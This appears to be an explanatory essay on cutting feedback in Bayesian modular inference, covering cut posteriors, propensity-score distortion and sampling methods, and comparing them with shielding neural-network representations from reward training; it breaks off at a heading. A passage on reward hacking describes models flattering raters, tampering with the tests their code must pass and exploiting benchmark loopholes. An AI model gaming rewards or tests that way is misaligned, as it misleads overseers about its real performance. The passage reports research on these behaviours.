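# Cutting feedback in Bayesian inference and its use for protecting learned representations from reward

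## Background on Bayesian modules, propensity scores and reward training

Cutting feedback is a technique in Bayesian statistics for models that join several parts, called modules. Each module has its own data and its own unknown quantities, some of which other modules also use. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses all the data to estimate every shared quantity. With a cut, a doubtful module still uses a trusted module's estimates, but the doubtful module's data no longer affect those estimates.

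In causal inference, cutting feedback protects the propensity score, the probability that a person with given measured characteristics receives a treatment. Researchers estimate the score from records of who received the treatment, then use it to compare the outcomes of treated and untreated people. If they fit both steps as a single model, the outcome data can change the estimated score, even though the outcomes came later and had no part in deciding who got the treatment.

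Something similar can happen inside a neural network. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the internal features of a small language model during training that rewarded it for solving mathematics problems. Features for arithmetic operators, step breaks and the markers around formulas grew stronger, while features for the objects and units in the problems grew weaker. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the experiments did not show that the shift did any harm.

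A cut in Bayesian inference can stop an outcome model from influencing a propensity score, and a similar cut in a neural network could stop a reward from influencing a representation. Research on Bayesian inference and reward training has not settled whether this would keep the representation accurate when an AI system relies on it for many tasks, or what the system would give up in exchange. The case for the comparison has to draw on both fields.

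### Priors, likelihoods and shared parameters

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of an unknown quantity (a parameter) is before the analyst sees the data. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value. The analyst multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the total is one. This gives the posterior, which expresses how plausible each value is afterwards.

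Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, works through an example with two sources of data. Surveys in 13 countries counted how many women in a sample carried high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), which cause cervical cancer, and cancer registries counted cases in the same populations. The surveys alone give a posterior for the share of infected women in each country. The model also makes the logarithm of the cancer rate a straight-line function of that share. The cancer counts therefore affect the infection estimates too under the full posterior, the ordinary Bayesian one in which every module informs every shared parameter. If a country has more cancer than expected from its survey, the full posterior tends to raise its estimated infection rate, which brings the country closer to the line.

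This influence of later data on earlier parameters is called feedback. The survey module is upstream because its estimates pass to the cancer module, which is downstream.

When every module is correct, feedback helps, and Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) note in *Better together?* that the joint model then makes the best use of the data. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. Feedback from a misspecified module can distort the estimates in a correct one. Plummer considered the straight-line formula speculative, and when he estimated its slope with and without feedback, the two distributions barely overlapped. This is evidence that the feedback was strong, but it doesn't establish which slope is closer to the truth.

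*Issues in Modelling*, a chapter of The BUGS Book, which covers a family of programs for Bayesian analysis, gives a smaller example of the damage. It fits a line to points whose horizontal positions are measured with error. The measured positions are 1, 2, 3 and so on. With feedback, the estimated true positions of the third, fourth and fifth points are 2.90, 5.59 and 3.40, because those values let the line pass closer to the data. This places the fourth point beyond the fifth. The uncertainty intervals overlap a good deal, so the reversal is far from certain, but an analyst who knows that the points belong in order has reason to distrust it. Without feedback, the estimates stay near the measured values, and the fitted line has a wider band of uncertainty.

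The cut posterior comes from estimating the upstream parameters from upstream data alone, then estimating the downstream parameters given them, which discards information that might have been useful. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes the choice of whether to cut as a trade-off between bias and variance, because a cut can remove a systematic error but make estimates less precise. Partial feedback, which statisticians call semi-modular inference, gives downstream evidence reduced weight in estimating the upstream parameters. According to *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026), it was originally proposed because the ordinary posterior can outperform the cut posterior when the misspecification is only moderate.

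### Confounding and the propensity score

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a new drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Number | Given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 24 (30%) | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 20 | 1 (5%) | 8 (10%) |
| All | 200 | 100 | 25 (25%) | 16 (16%) |

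Treated patients had a lower death rate than untreated patients among both the severe and the mild cases, but a higher death rate overall, which makes the drug look dangerous. Severity is a confounder because it affects both who gets the drug and who dies, so the overall comparison mixes the effect of severity with the effect of the drug.

The propensity score here is 0.8 for a severe case and 0.2 for a mild one. Comparing patients who have the same score gives a reduction in deaths of ten percentage points in one group and five in the other. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, the score adds nothing to a comparison by severity. It becomes useful when a study records age, blood pressure, earlier illnesses and dozens of other covariates, because it condenses them into one number. This is justified by the balancing property, which is that treatment is independent of the measured covariates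 among people with the same propensity score. The score cannot correct for unrecorded factors that also influenced doctors' decisions.

In real studies, researchers have to estimate the score, usually by regressing treatment on the covariates. This regression is the upstream module, and the downstream module relates outcomes to treatment and score. Suppose the hospital records ten grades of severity, and the outcome module wrongly assumes that the death rate rises linearly with the score. A joint fit can make the outcome data fit that line better by moving patients' scores away from the treatment rates in the doctors' records. Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob (2021), in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, give the usual reason for keeping the stages apart, which is that treatment in a randomised trial is assigned before the outcome occurs, so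 it seems natural to estimate assignment probabilities without the outcome. Citing earlier work, they add that joint modelling may bias the results, and claim only that a modular approach provides "some mitigation".

### Where modular inference came from

The most studied case comes from drug research. Pharmacokinetics studies how the body processes a drug, such as how fast its concentration in the blood falls, and pharmacodynamics studies the drug's effects on the body. A model of the effects needs the concentrations as input, so the pharmacokinetic model is naturally upstream of the pharmacodynamic one. Researchers generally consider the pharmacokinetic part better understood, and Jacob and colleagues say this belief is why Bennett and Wakefield fit it separately, on its own data, in 2001.

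Fitting in sequence can be faster and more robust, as Plummer observes, but if the analyst passes on only a single best estimate, the second stage ignores the uncertainty around it. The BUGS programs addressed this with a function called "cut", which passes on the whole range of plausible upstream values. The manual compares it to a valve because information flows through it in only one direction. The function spread before anyone had established what it computed, and Plummer showed that its algorithm does not converge to a well-defined distribution.

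Other fields arrived at the same device independently. Economists had long used two-step estimators, in which the fitted values from one regression enter another. Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009), in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*, treated the problem in general terms and applied their suggestions to three computer simulations of complex processes. They worried that Bayes' theorem can give a suspect source of information too much influence over the others. This can easily happen with a simulator, because an analyst who tunes it to field measurements may end up with settings that make up for flaws in the code. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists later uses in air pollution studies, archaeology and causal inference.

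The practice has never replaced joint modelling, even in pharmacology. A review, *Pharmacokinetic pharmacodynamic modeling of analgesics and sedatives in children*, calls simultaneous estimation the "gold standard" and recommends the sequential method when the joint model is too unstable to fit. Analysts also combine the two. In *Population pharmacokinetics/pharmacodynamics analysis confirming biosimilarity of SB16 to reference denosumab*, the researchers fixed the population-level pharmacokinetic values before modelling the drug's effect, but used both pharmacokinetic and effect data to estimate each individual's values. An analyst who decides to cut feedback therefore still has to choose which parameters to protect.

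### Representations, policies and rewards

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called weights. Its intermediate values encode features of the input, such as whether a word is a unit of measurement. Features that several outputs or training objectives use form a shared representation.

Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and a gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. If two losses depend on the same weights, a step that lowers one also changes the features available to the other, which resembles feedback through a shared parameter. A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the training signal from passing back through it, and is the candidate counterpart of the cut.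 Freezing is more restrictive because it holds a set of weights fixed against every loss.

Influence from a downstream loss can also be useful. *JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a system that learns to imitate demonstrated actions. Two losses train its encoder and the layers above, one for choosing the right action and the other for predicting the representation of what comes next. When the researchers removed the action loss's gradient, the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, fell from 181 to 24 out of 384. An imitation loss is not a reward, but the result is a reason not to treat all downstream influence as contamination.

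A policy is the part of a system that chooses actions or outputs, and training adjusts it to increase reward. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's policy as a mapping from a prompt to a distribution over responses. The reward in that setting is one for a correct response, such as a program that passes its tests, and zero otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples responses, scores them and changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Unless something blocks the gradient, this also changes the weights that compute the shared features.

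Many qualities that developers want, such as helpfulness, have no automatic test. For these, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, developers use human judgements to train a separate reward model, which supplies the reward for training the main model. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one response to the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

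The policy then trains against the finished reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses, so it does not directly limit how far the policy's internal features may move.

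### Reward hacking and reward-driven distortion

Reward model scores and test suite results are both stand-ins for what people want. Reward hacking means earning high reward in ways the designers did not intend. A model might write longer and more flattering answers because raters tended to like them, or tamper with the tests that its code has to pass. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that on a tool-use benchmark, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a version tuned by reinforcement learning, did so at 13.9%. The comparison covers only one model family, and exploit rates do not measure the state of either model's features.

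Reward-driven distortion is a change in a shared representation that raises reward but makes the representation less accurate or less useful for its other purposes. It differs from reward hacking, which concerns how the system earns its score rather than what the features encode. The two may well occur together, but neither requires the other.

Reward hacking can occur without distorting a model's representation. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-n selection, in which a fixed model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Because the weights are fixed, the representation cannot change. Raising n improves the chosen answers at first. As n grows further, the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one whose score overstates its quality, much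 as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the item. The reward model's score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then declines. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this rise and fall in accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems.

Distortion without hacking has to be illustrated with a constructed case. In this one, a network reads patients' notes and uses the same features to decide whom a nurse should call first and to estimate kidney function. The reward perfectly measures how good the order of calls is. Kidney function hardly affects that order, so the features that encode it fade during training and the network uses their capacity for something else. The reward rises as the designers intended, but the kidney estimates get worse.

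The published evidence matches only parts of this case. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, reward rose while features for problem content weakened, but most of the early gain came from putting answers in the form the grader required, and the weaker features were not shown to harm any other task. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that a model shared across Atari games lost diversity in its features as its performance collapsed. A survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the same association in several other studies, as a correlation. Reinforcement learning may even change a model's features less than the alternatives do. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that it left most of a language model's original features in place, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, created many new features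 and erased others.

Any block on the gradient acts on the path from reward to shared features, so it directly addresses only one of the two problems, distortion. Hacking still occurred in the best-of-n experiments, where the reward did not change any of the model's weights.

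## The cut posterior and how it is computed

Feedback needs at least two modules. The upstream data z depend on a parameter φ, and the downstream data w depend on both φ and a second parameter η. In Plummer's cancer example, z is the survey counts, φ the infection rates, w the cancer cases, and η the intercept and slope of the line relating cancer to infection. Plummer used this two-module system to define the cut exactly. The two-module system is general enough for many applications, according to *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2022).

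### The full posterior and the cut posterior

A vertical bar means "given", so p(φ|z) is the distribution of φ given the upstream data. The analyst has a prior p(φ) for the upstream parameter and a prior p(η|φ) for the downstream one. Multiplying the priors by the two likelihoods gives the full posterior, up to a constant:

p(φ, η | z, w) ∝ p(φ) p(z|φ) × p(η|φ) p(w|φ, η)

The first two factors make up the upstream module and the last two the downstream module. The same distribution also splits into a part for φ and a part for η given φ:

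Full posterior: p(φ|z, w) p(η|φ, w)

The upstream data z are absent from the second factor because, once φ is fixed, they carry no further information about η. The cut posterior changes only the first factor:

Cut posterior: p(φ|z) p(η|φ, w)

Both distributions therefore use the same rule for estimating η from a given φ. They differ in which data inform φ, and averaging over η shows exactly how:

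p(φ|z, w) ∝ p(φ|z) p(w|φ), where p(w|φ) = ∫ p(w|φ, η) p(η|φ) dη

The feedback term p(w|φ) is the probability of the downstream data w given φ, averaged over the prior on η. Multiplying by it shifts the full posterior towards values of φ that make w likely. If the downstream module is wrong, those may not be the values that produced z, so the cut posterior leaves the term out.

### A worked example with an unknown offset

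*Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (Yu, Nott and Smith, 2021) illustrates the danger with an example from Liu, Bayarri and Berger. An analyst has 100 reliable observations z with mean φ and 1,000 biased observations w with mean φ + η, all with a variance of one. The offset η could be the constant error of a badly calibrated instrument. The prior on φ is flat, so it favours no value. The analyst is confident that the offset is small and gives it a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. In truth φ is 0 and η is 1, which is ten prior standard deviations from zero. Suppose the sample means of z and w are exactly 0 and 1.

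The mean of 100 observations has a variance of 0.01, so z alone gives φ a normal distribution with mean 0 and sd 0.1. The mean of w differs from φ by the offset, which has a prior variance of 0.01, and by sampling error, which has a variance of 0.001. As a function of φ, the feedback term is therefore a bell curve centred on 1 with a variance of 0.011. Multiplying two bell curves gives a third. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of their precisions, and its mean is the average of their means weighted by precision:

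Precision: 100 + 90.9 = 190.9, so the sd is 1/√190.9 ≈ 0.072

Mean: (100 × 0 + 90.9 × 1) / 190.9 ≈ 0.476

The full posterior is centred almost five standard deviations from the centre of either curve, and it is narrower than both. The true value of φ is 6.6 posterior standard deviations from its centre. The posterior's width of 0.072 gives no sign of this error. In this model the width depends only on the sample sizes and the prior variance, so it would be the same if the two samples agreed perfectly.

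The cut posterior for φ is the posterior given z alone, with mean 0 and sd 0.1. For a given φ, the analyst estimates η by combining the prior (precision 100) with the biased sample (precision 1,000), which gives a mean of 0.909 × (1 − φ) and an sd of 0.030. Averaging this distribution of η over the cut or the full posterior for φ gives the last column of the table.

| Method | φ: mean (sd) | η: mean (sd) |
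|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.476 (0.072) | 0.476 (0.072) |
| Cut posterior | 0 (0.100) | 0.909 (0.096) |
| Point estimate of φ, treated as known | 0 (none) | 0.909 (0.030) |
| True value | 0 | 1 |

In the full posterior, z constrains φ to be near zero exactly as strongly as the prior constrains η to be near zero. The two parameters have to add up to about 1, so each takes half of the discrepancy. The cut posterior correctly assigns nearly all of it to the offset, η. The estimate of η is still below 1 because the cut protects φ from the faulty module but leaves the overconfident prior in place, which pulls η towards zero.

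That prior on the offset causes the damage, not the biased sample itself. If the analyst had given the offset a prior sd of 1, the full posterior for φ would have had a mean of about 0.01 and an sd just under 0.1, almost the same as the cut posterior. The large sample also adds little information about φ, because more biased observations cannot remove the uncertainty about the offset. Even an unlimited number of them would reduce the sd of φ only from 0.1 to 0.071.

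*Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* reports a similar test on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 20 reliable and 1,000 biased observations. The true values of φ and η were both 5, and the prior on the offset was again too narrow. With a broad prior on φ, nominal 95% intervals from the full posterior contained the true φ in 81% of the data sets, compared with 94% for the cut posterior. With a confident but wrong prior on φ, coverage fell to 43% for the full posterior and 81% for the cut posterior, which does not protect against errors inside the upstream module.

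### Why a point estimate is not enough

An analyst can also block feedback with a two-step estimator, which treats a single best estimate of φ as known downstream. Jacob and colleagues describe the cut as a probabilistic version of this method. In the bottom rows of the table, both methods estimate the offset at 0.909. The two-step estimator's 95% interval (0.85 to 0.97) excludes the true value of 1, while the cut's wider interval (0.72 to 1.10) includes it.

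Under the cut, about 0.0009 of the variance of η comes from estimating η when φ is known, and about 0.0083 comes from uncertainty about φ. Using a point estimate of φ omits the second part, which is nine-tenths of the total.

The loss was larger still in the cancer study, where Plummer put the corresponding share at 0.98, meaning almost all the uncertainty about the slope came from uncertainty about the infection rates. By that figure, plugging in the best estimates of those rates would have produced an interval about a seventh as wide as it should be.

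### Why the OpenBUGS algorithm has no fixed target

The formula for the cut posterior is short, but drawing values from it is hard. Programs such as OpenBUGS use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long sequence of random values, each depending on the last. Over time, the share of values in each region approaches that region's posterior probability. In a two-module model, each round updates φ given the current η, then η given the new φ.

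The "cut" function changes the update of φ by ignoring the likelihood of w. If the program can draw φ exactly from p(φ|z), and then η exactly from p(η|φ, w), each pair is an independent draw from the cut posterior. In most models the program cannot draw η exactly, so it takes a random step from the current η. If η already has the right distribution for the current φ, this step preserves it. But φ has just changed, and the current η was drawn using the previous value. Ordinary MCMC avoids this problem because its update of φ depends on η. The cut update of φ does not, so η lags behind φ by an amount that depends on the sampler used.

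A standard repair would be to accept or reject each step after comparing the target density at the new point with the density at the old one. The density of the cut posterior is proportional to

p(φ) p(z|φ) p(η|φ) p(w|φ, η) / p(w|φ)

MCMC can normally ignore normalising constants because they cancel when it compares the density at the current and proposed values. The cut posterior's normalising term, p(w|φ), does not cancel because it changes with φ. It is also an integral over every possible η, with a closed form only in very simple models. To sample correctly from the cut posterior, the program would have to calculate p(w|φ), which is the feedback term that the cut is meant to remove.

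Plummer demonstrated the consequence on the data from 13 countries by running the same cut model in OpenBUGS with three of its sampling methods. Each method's two parallel chains agreed with each other, which analysts usually take as a sign of convergence, yet the three methods gave different distributions for the slope. The distribution closest to the correct answer did not come from the program's default method, and Plummer would not have known which to prefer without a separate calculation. The example was hard for the algorithm because OpenBUGS draws the infection rates directly, so φ makes large jumps that η cannot follow.

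The faulty algorithm remained in use after the warning. *Bayesian palaeoclimate reconstruction from zero-inflated count-compositional pollen data* (2026) notes that it underlies some existing methods for inferring past climates.

### Multiple imputation and its cost

Plummer's separate calculation used multiple imputation. The analyst draws many values of φ from p(φ|z), fits the downstream model once for each value as if φ were known, and pools the results. No fit affects the distribution of φ, and the spread between fits carries the uncertainty about φ into the pooled result. Plummer used 1,000 draws to estimate the whole distribution of the slope. A shortcut with 20 draws, which assumes the result is roughly normal, gave the right centre and width but was less accurate in the tails.

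Plummer also proposed a way to improve the single-chain algorithm. When φ jumps to a new value, the program moves it there in small steps along a straight line, updating η at each step so that it can adjust gradually, and keeps only the last η. In the cancer example, the result kept changing as the number of steps grew, and settled somewhere between 64 and 128 steps. Plummer presented the method as approximate, with only a heuristic justification, and the user has to check that the number of steps is large enough.

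When each downstream fit needs its own MCMC run, the method is called nested MCMC. It remains the usual reference for accuracy. *Nested MCMC for Uncertainty Propagation in Spatial Modeling of Temporal Long-Memory* (2026) applies it to brain scans. The upstream stage estimates a map for each person of how long fluctuations in brain activity persist, and the downstream stage compares the maps across a population, with a separate run for each draw. The running time grows with the number of draws and the difficulty of each fit. *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (Song, Pramanik and Datta, 2025) reports a running time of 330 hours for a study of air pollution and heart disease in California.

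### The closest distribution that blocks feedback

Faster methods rely on a different way of defining the cut posterior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between their densities, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Consider every joint distribution q in which φ has the distribution p(φ|z), so that w has no influence on it. The divergence of q from the full posterior splits into two parts:

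KL(q, full posterior) = KL(p(φ|z), p(φ|z, w)) + the average over φ of KL(q(η|φ), p(η|φ, w))

The first part is the same for every q under consideration. The second is zero when q's distribution for η given φ is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and this choice of q is the cut posterior. Yu and colleagues used this argument to prove that the cut posterior is the closest distribution to the full posterior among those that keep p(φ|z) as the marginal distribution of φ.

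Liu and Goudie (2024), in *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, extended the result to models with more complicated structures. Both versions of the theorem assume that the analyst has already decided to block feedback. The proof shows how to estimate the downstream parameters given that decision, but does not justify it.

### Modules in larger models

With many data sources, the boundaries between modules are not obvious. Frazier and Nott say that researchers have not settled on a general definition of a module. Liu and Goudie offer one for any model that can be drawn as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it and never form a loop.

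The analyst first divides the observed data into groups. From each group, the analyst follows the arrows backwards and adds every parameter along the way, up to and including the first observed quantity that belongs to another group. The resulting module contains everything needed for ordinary Bayesian inference about its own parameters. Modules can overlap, and feedback passes through the parameters they share.

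The arrows also determine which module can be upstream. One module is the parent of another if an arrow runs from a variable they share to a variable that only the other contains. Sometimes this holds in both directions, and the analyst can choose which module is the parent. Liu and Goudie advise making the more suspect module the child.

The main example is a large disease study that records only a rough proxy for each person's exposure to some risk, supplemented by a small, careful validation study that records both the proxy and the true exposure. Both studies contain information about how the proxy relates to the exposure and how exposure varies with people's other characteristics. If the validation study is the parent, it alone determines those two relationships, and the main study is then used to estimate the effect of exposure on disease. Reversing the order is allowed but pointless,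 because the main study's module contains every parameter in the model, so the cut would discard all the validation data.

To create three or more modules, Liu and Goudie split an existing module in two and repeat as needed. Splitting a module leaves the estimates in its ancestors unchanged. The analyst then estimates each module after all its ancestors. Liu and Goudie also define a cut within a single module, which makes some parameters follow their prior, unaffected by the module's own data. In the disease study, an analyst could use this cut to stop the disease outcomes from altering the estimates of each person's exposure.

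### Variational and neural methods

Variational inference replaces random sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a family of manageable distributions, such as normal ones, and adjusts their settings to minimise the KL divergence from the target. Yu and colleagues apply this in two stages. They fit an approximation to p(φ|z), hold it fixed, and then fit a distribution for η given φ, using the full posterior as the target. Because the distribution of φ can no longer change, p(w|φ) does not affect which distribution of η is best, so the program never has to compute it. They report that their method is about ten times faster than existing MCMC methods.

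A common simplification is to choose a family in which φ and η are independent. Yu and colleagues found that in the offset example this gives exactly the right cut distribution for φ but too narrow a distribution for η, equivalent to conditioning on a point estimate of φ. With the numbers used above, the sd of η would be 0.030 instead of 0.096. An approximation can therefore block feedback completely and still fail to pass the uncertainty about φ on to η.

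One can also fit both stages at once. Song and colleagues note that earlier work computed cut posteriors this way, using a stop-gradient.

These methods need the upstream data and model, or at least an approximation to the upstream posterior, and researchers often have neither. The data may be confidential medical records, or the upstream analysis may be a climate simulation too large to rerun. NeVI-Cut, a method by Song and colleagues, needs only a file of upstream draws. Training minimises the KL divergence between an approximate distribution of η and the correct p(η|φ, w), averaged over the draws of φ. It never changes the draws, so feedback is impossible.

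The approximate distribution comes from a conditional normalizing flow, a neural network that takes φ and random noise and transforms the noise into a value of η. The transformation is invertible, so the program can calculate the density of that value. A flow can represent skewed distributions and distributions with several peaks, which a normal approximation cannot.

NeVI-Cut was tested on four real data sets, with nested MCMC as the reference for the three where it was feasible. On the cancer data, NeVI-Cut came closer to the reference than an earlier flow-based method did, and much closer than a simpler approximation did. NeVI-Cut saved little time there because nested MCMC needed only about a minute and a half. In the California study, which had 2,737 downstream parameters, NeVI-Cut took 35 hours compared with 330 for nested MCMC, and the results were nearly identical. A simpler approximation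 took under two hours but was overconfident.

In another application, health workers in Mozambique interview the families of children who have died, and an algorithm assigns a cause of death from the answers. The algorithm makes many mistakes, so researchers correct its totals with error rates estimated from a separate set of deaths with more reliable diagnoses. Those diagnoses are not public, so an analyst may have only the published draws from the posterior for the error rates. The cut prevents the uncorrected totals from altering the error rates. Some of the resulting distributions had several peaks, which NeVI-Cut reproduced and the simpler approximations smoothed into one.

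Song and colleagues also prove that a large enough network and enough upstream draws can make the error as small as the user likes. They work out the proof for a single downstream parameter, and the network size that guarantees a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of upstream parameters. The good results with many parameters therefore come from experiments, and the theorem does not guarantee them for networks of practical size.

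Song and colleagues argue for cutting partly because many analyses may share one upstream estimate, and they consider it inappropriate to revise that estimate to suit a single user's data or assumptions. Their examples include word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that language models use, although none of their four applications involves embeddings. This argument is close to the case for protecting a shared representation from reward, but Song and colleagues do not discuss reward or retraining the embeddings.

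### In what sense a cut posterior is not Bayesian

A cut posterior is a probability distribution, and each of its two factors comes from Bayes' theorem, but their product is not the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives for the joint model and all the data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* states that cut inference "is not Bayesian inference", because the downstream data do not inform the shared parameter.

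In the offset example, the analyst assumes that the biased sample has mean φ + η and that η is probably within 0.2 of zero. Under these assumptions, a sample mean of 1 is strong evidence that φ is well above zero. The cut uses the sample to revise η but ignores what the same assumptions imply about φ. An ordinary Bayesian analysis could produce the cut posterior only if its prior on φ were divided by p(w|φ), which would require the analyst to see the downstream data before choosing the prior.

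Plummer concludes that the cut posterior cannot represent one person's coherent beliefs. He suggests that it may represent a consensus between two people who see different data and communicate through summaries. On that reading, one scientist estimates infection rates from surveys and publishes the estimates with their uncertainty, and another uses these estimates to study cancer without revising them.

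Other statisticians defend the cut as a form of generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the likelihood with a loss that measures how badly each parameter value fits the data. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* gives the loss that produces a cut posterior:

−log p(z|φ) − log p(w|φ, η) + log p(w|φ)

The first two terms of the loss are the ordinary ones, and the third cancels the feedback. Frazier and Nott cite a proof that updating with this loss is order coherent, meaning that processing the data in batches gives the same answer as processing them all at once. The cut posterior therefore satisfies one of the consistency requirements that make Bayesian updating attractive, even though it is not the ordinary posterior of any single model of how the data arose.

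## How outcome feedback distorts a propensity score

The upstream parameters in a propensity score analysis are the coefficients of the treatment model, which measure how strongly each covariate influenced the choice of treatment. Analysts traditionally estimate these coefficients before comparing outcomes. In 2009, McCandless, Gustafson and Austin proposed a Bayesian method that fits the treatment and outcome models together. In *Cutting Feedback in Bayesian Regression Adjustment for the Propensity Score* (2010), McCandless, Douglas and colleagues warned that the outcomes could bias the score under this method, and proposed cutting the feedback from the outcome model to the treatment model.

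### Two likelihoods with the same coefficients

Let X be 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, Y the outcome, and C₁ to Cₚ the measured covariates. The treatment model is a logistic regression:

Log-odds of treatment: S = γ₀ + γ₁C₁ + … + γₚCₚ

S is the propensity score on the log-odds scale, where zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. The outcome model uses S in place of the separate covariates. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is:

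Log-odds of the outcome: α + βX + ξS

Here β is the effect of the treatment and ξ is the slope on the score. When the outcome is the time until a stroke, the same expression gives the logarithm of the hazard, the rate of strokes among people who have not yet had one.

The joint likelihood multiplies two probabilities for each person i, one for the treatment and one for the outcome:

∏ p(Xᵢ | Cᵢ, γ) × p(Yᵢ | Xᵢ, Sᵢ, α, β, ξ), where Sᵢ depends on γ

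The coefficients γ appear in both factors. The full posterior therefore gives more weight to values of γ that fit the treatments and the outcomes together, even if other values fit the treatments better.

McCandless and colleagues describe ξ as a "throttle" on the feedback. Differentiating the outcome likelihood shows why. In the yes-or-no model, a small increase in γⱼ changes the log-likelihood of the outcomes at the rate

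ξ × Σ Cᵢⱼ (Yᵢ − predicted probability for person i)

If ξ is zero, the outcomes do not affect any coefficient, and γ has the same posterior as in a logistic regression of treatment on the covariates. For given prediction errors, doubling ξ doubles the pull on γⱼ. The sum is close to zero if the errors are unrelated to the covariate. Strong distortion therefore requires both a large ξ and an outcome model that is systematically wrong for people with high or low values of some covariate.

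### The proportionality restriction

Such errors are hard to avoid when the outcome model contains only the score. Writing out S in full gives:

α + βX + ξγ₀ + ξγ₁C₁ + … + ξγₚCₚ

Each covariate's effect on the outcome has to equal ξ times its effect on treatment. If doctors gave diabetes twice as much weight as smoking when they prescribed a drug, diabetes must also raise the risk of the outcome twice as much as smoking does, though there is no medical reason to expect this.

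In the 2010 paper's statin study, patients aged 75 to 84 were slightly less likely to start a statin than those aged 65 to 74 (γ = −0.156), and patients with high blood fats were much more likely to (γ = 2.523). The two-stage estimate of the slope was 0.126. Applied to individual patients, these estimates imply that high blood fats raise the stroke rate by 37% and that the older group's stroke rate is 2% lower than the younger group's, although stroke risk actually rises steeply with age.

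This does little harm in a two-stage analysis, which needs only the average outcome among people with the same score. The formula can describe that average well even if it is wrong about the older and younger people who share a score. Zigler (2013), in *The central role of Bayes theorem for joint estimation of causal effects*, explains why a joint fit is different. Bayes' theorem needs a model for all the observed data, and the correct factorisation is

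p(X, Y | C) = p(X | C) × p(Y | X, C)

The joint method replaces the last factor with p(Y | X, S). The two factors generally differ because people with the same score can have different covariates and different risks. Researchers use propensity scores to avoid modeling how every covariate affects the outcome, but Bayes' theorem requires that model, so the outcome module is misspecified by design.

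McCandless and colleagues suggested that a more flexible curve relating the outcome to the score could reduce the feedback. Zigler's argument implies that no such curve is enough in general, because it would still assign the same risk to everyone with the same score and treatment.

### How the score loses its balancing property

The balancing property holds because two people with a true propensity score of 0.3 each had a 30% chance of treatment, whatever their covariates. Equivalently, treated and untreated people with the same score have the same distribution of covariates (Kaplan, 2016, *Causal inference with large-scale assessments in education from a Bayesian perspective*).

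The argument depends on the score being the actual probability of treatment. *Causal Inference Under Mis-Specification* (Stephens, Nobre and colleagues, 2023) points out that the proof works only at the true value of γ. If the treatment model is correct, an estimate from the treatment records approaches that value as the sample grows. If the outcome model is misspecified, an estimate from the joint likelihood generally approaches a value that compromises between fitting the two models.

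Suppose doctors gave a drug with no effect to 20 of 100 frail patients and 60 of 100 diabetic patients, with no patient in both groups. The death rate is 30% among the frail patients and 10% among the diabetic ones. Suppose also that among the hospital's other patients, those with higher propensity scores die more often. The two groups break this pattern, because the diabetic patients have a higher score than the frail patients but a lower death rate. A joint fit can reduce the conflict by moving the two groups' scores closer together. In the extreme case, both groups get a score of 0.4, their combined treatment rate, instead of 0.2 and 0.6.

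| Patients with an estimated score of 0.4 | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Diabetic | 60 | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| Both groups | 80 | 12 (15%) | 120 | 28 (23%) |

A quarter of the treated patients are frail, compared with two-thirds of the untreated, so the useless drug seems to reduce the death rate from 23% to 15%. With the correct scores of 0.2 and 0.6, the analyst would compare treated and untreated patients separately among the frail and the diabetic, and would find no effect.

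### Statins and stroke in 90,324 patients

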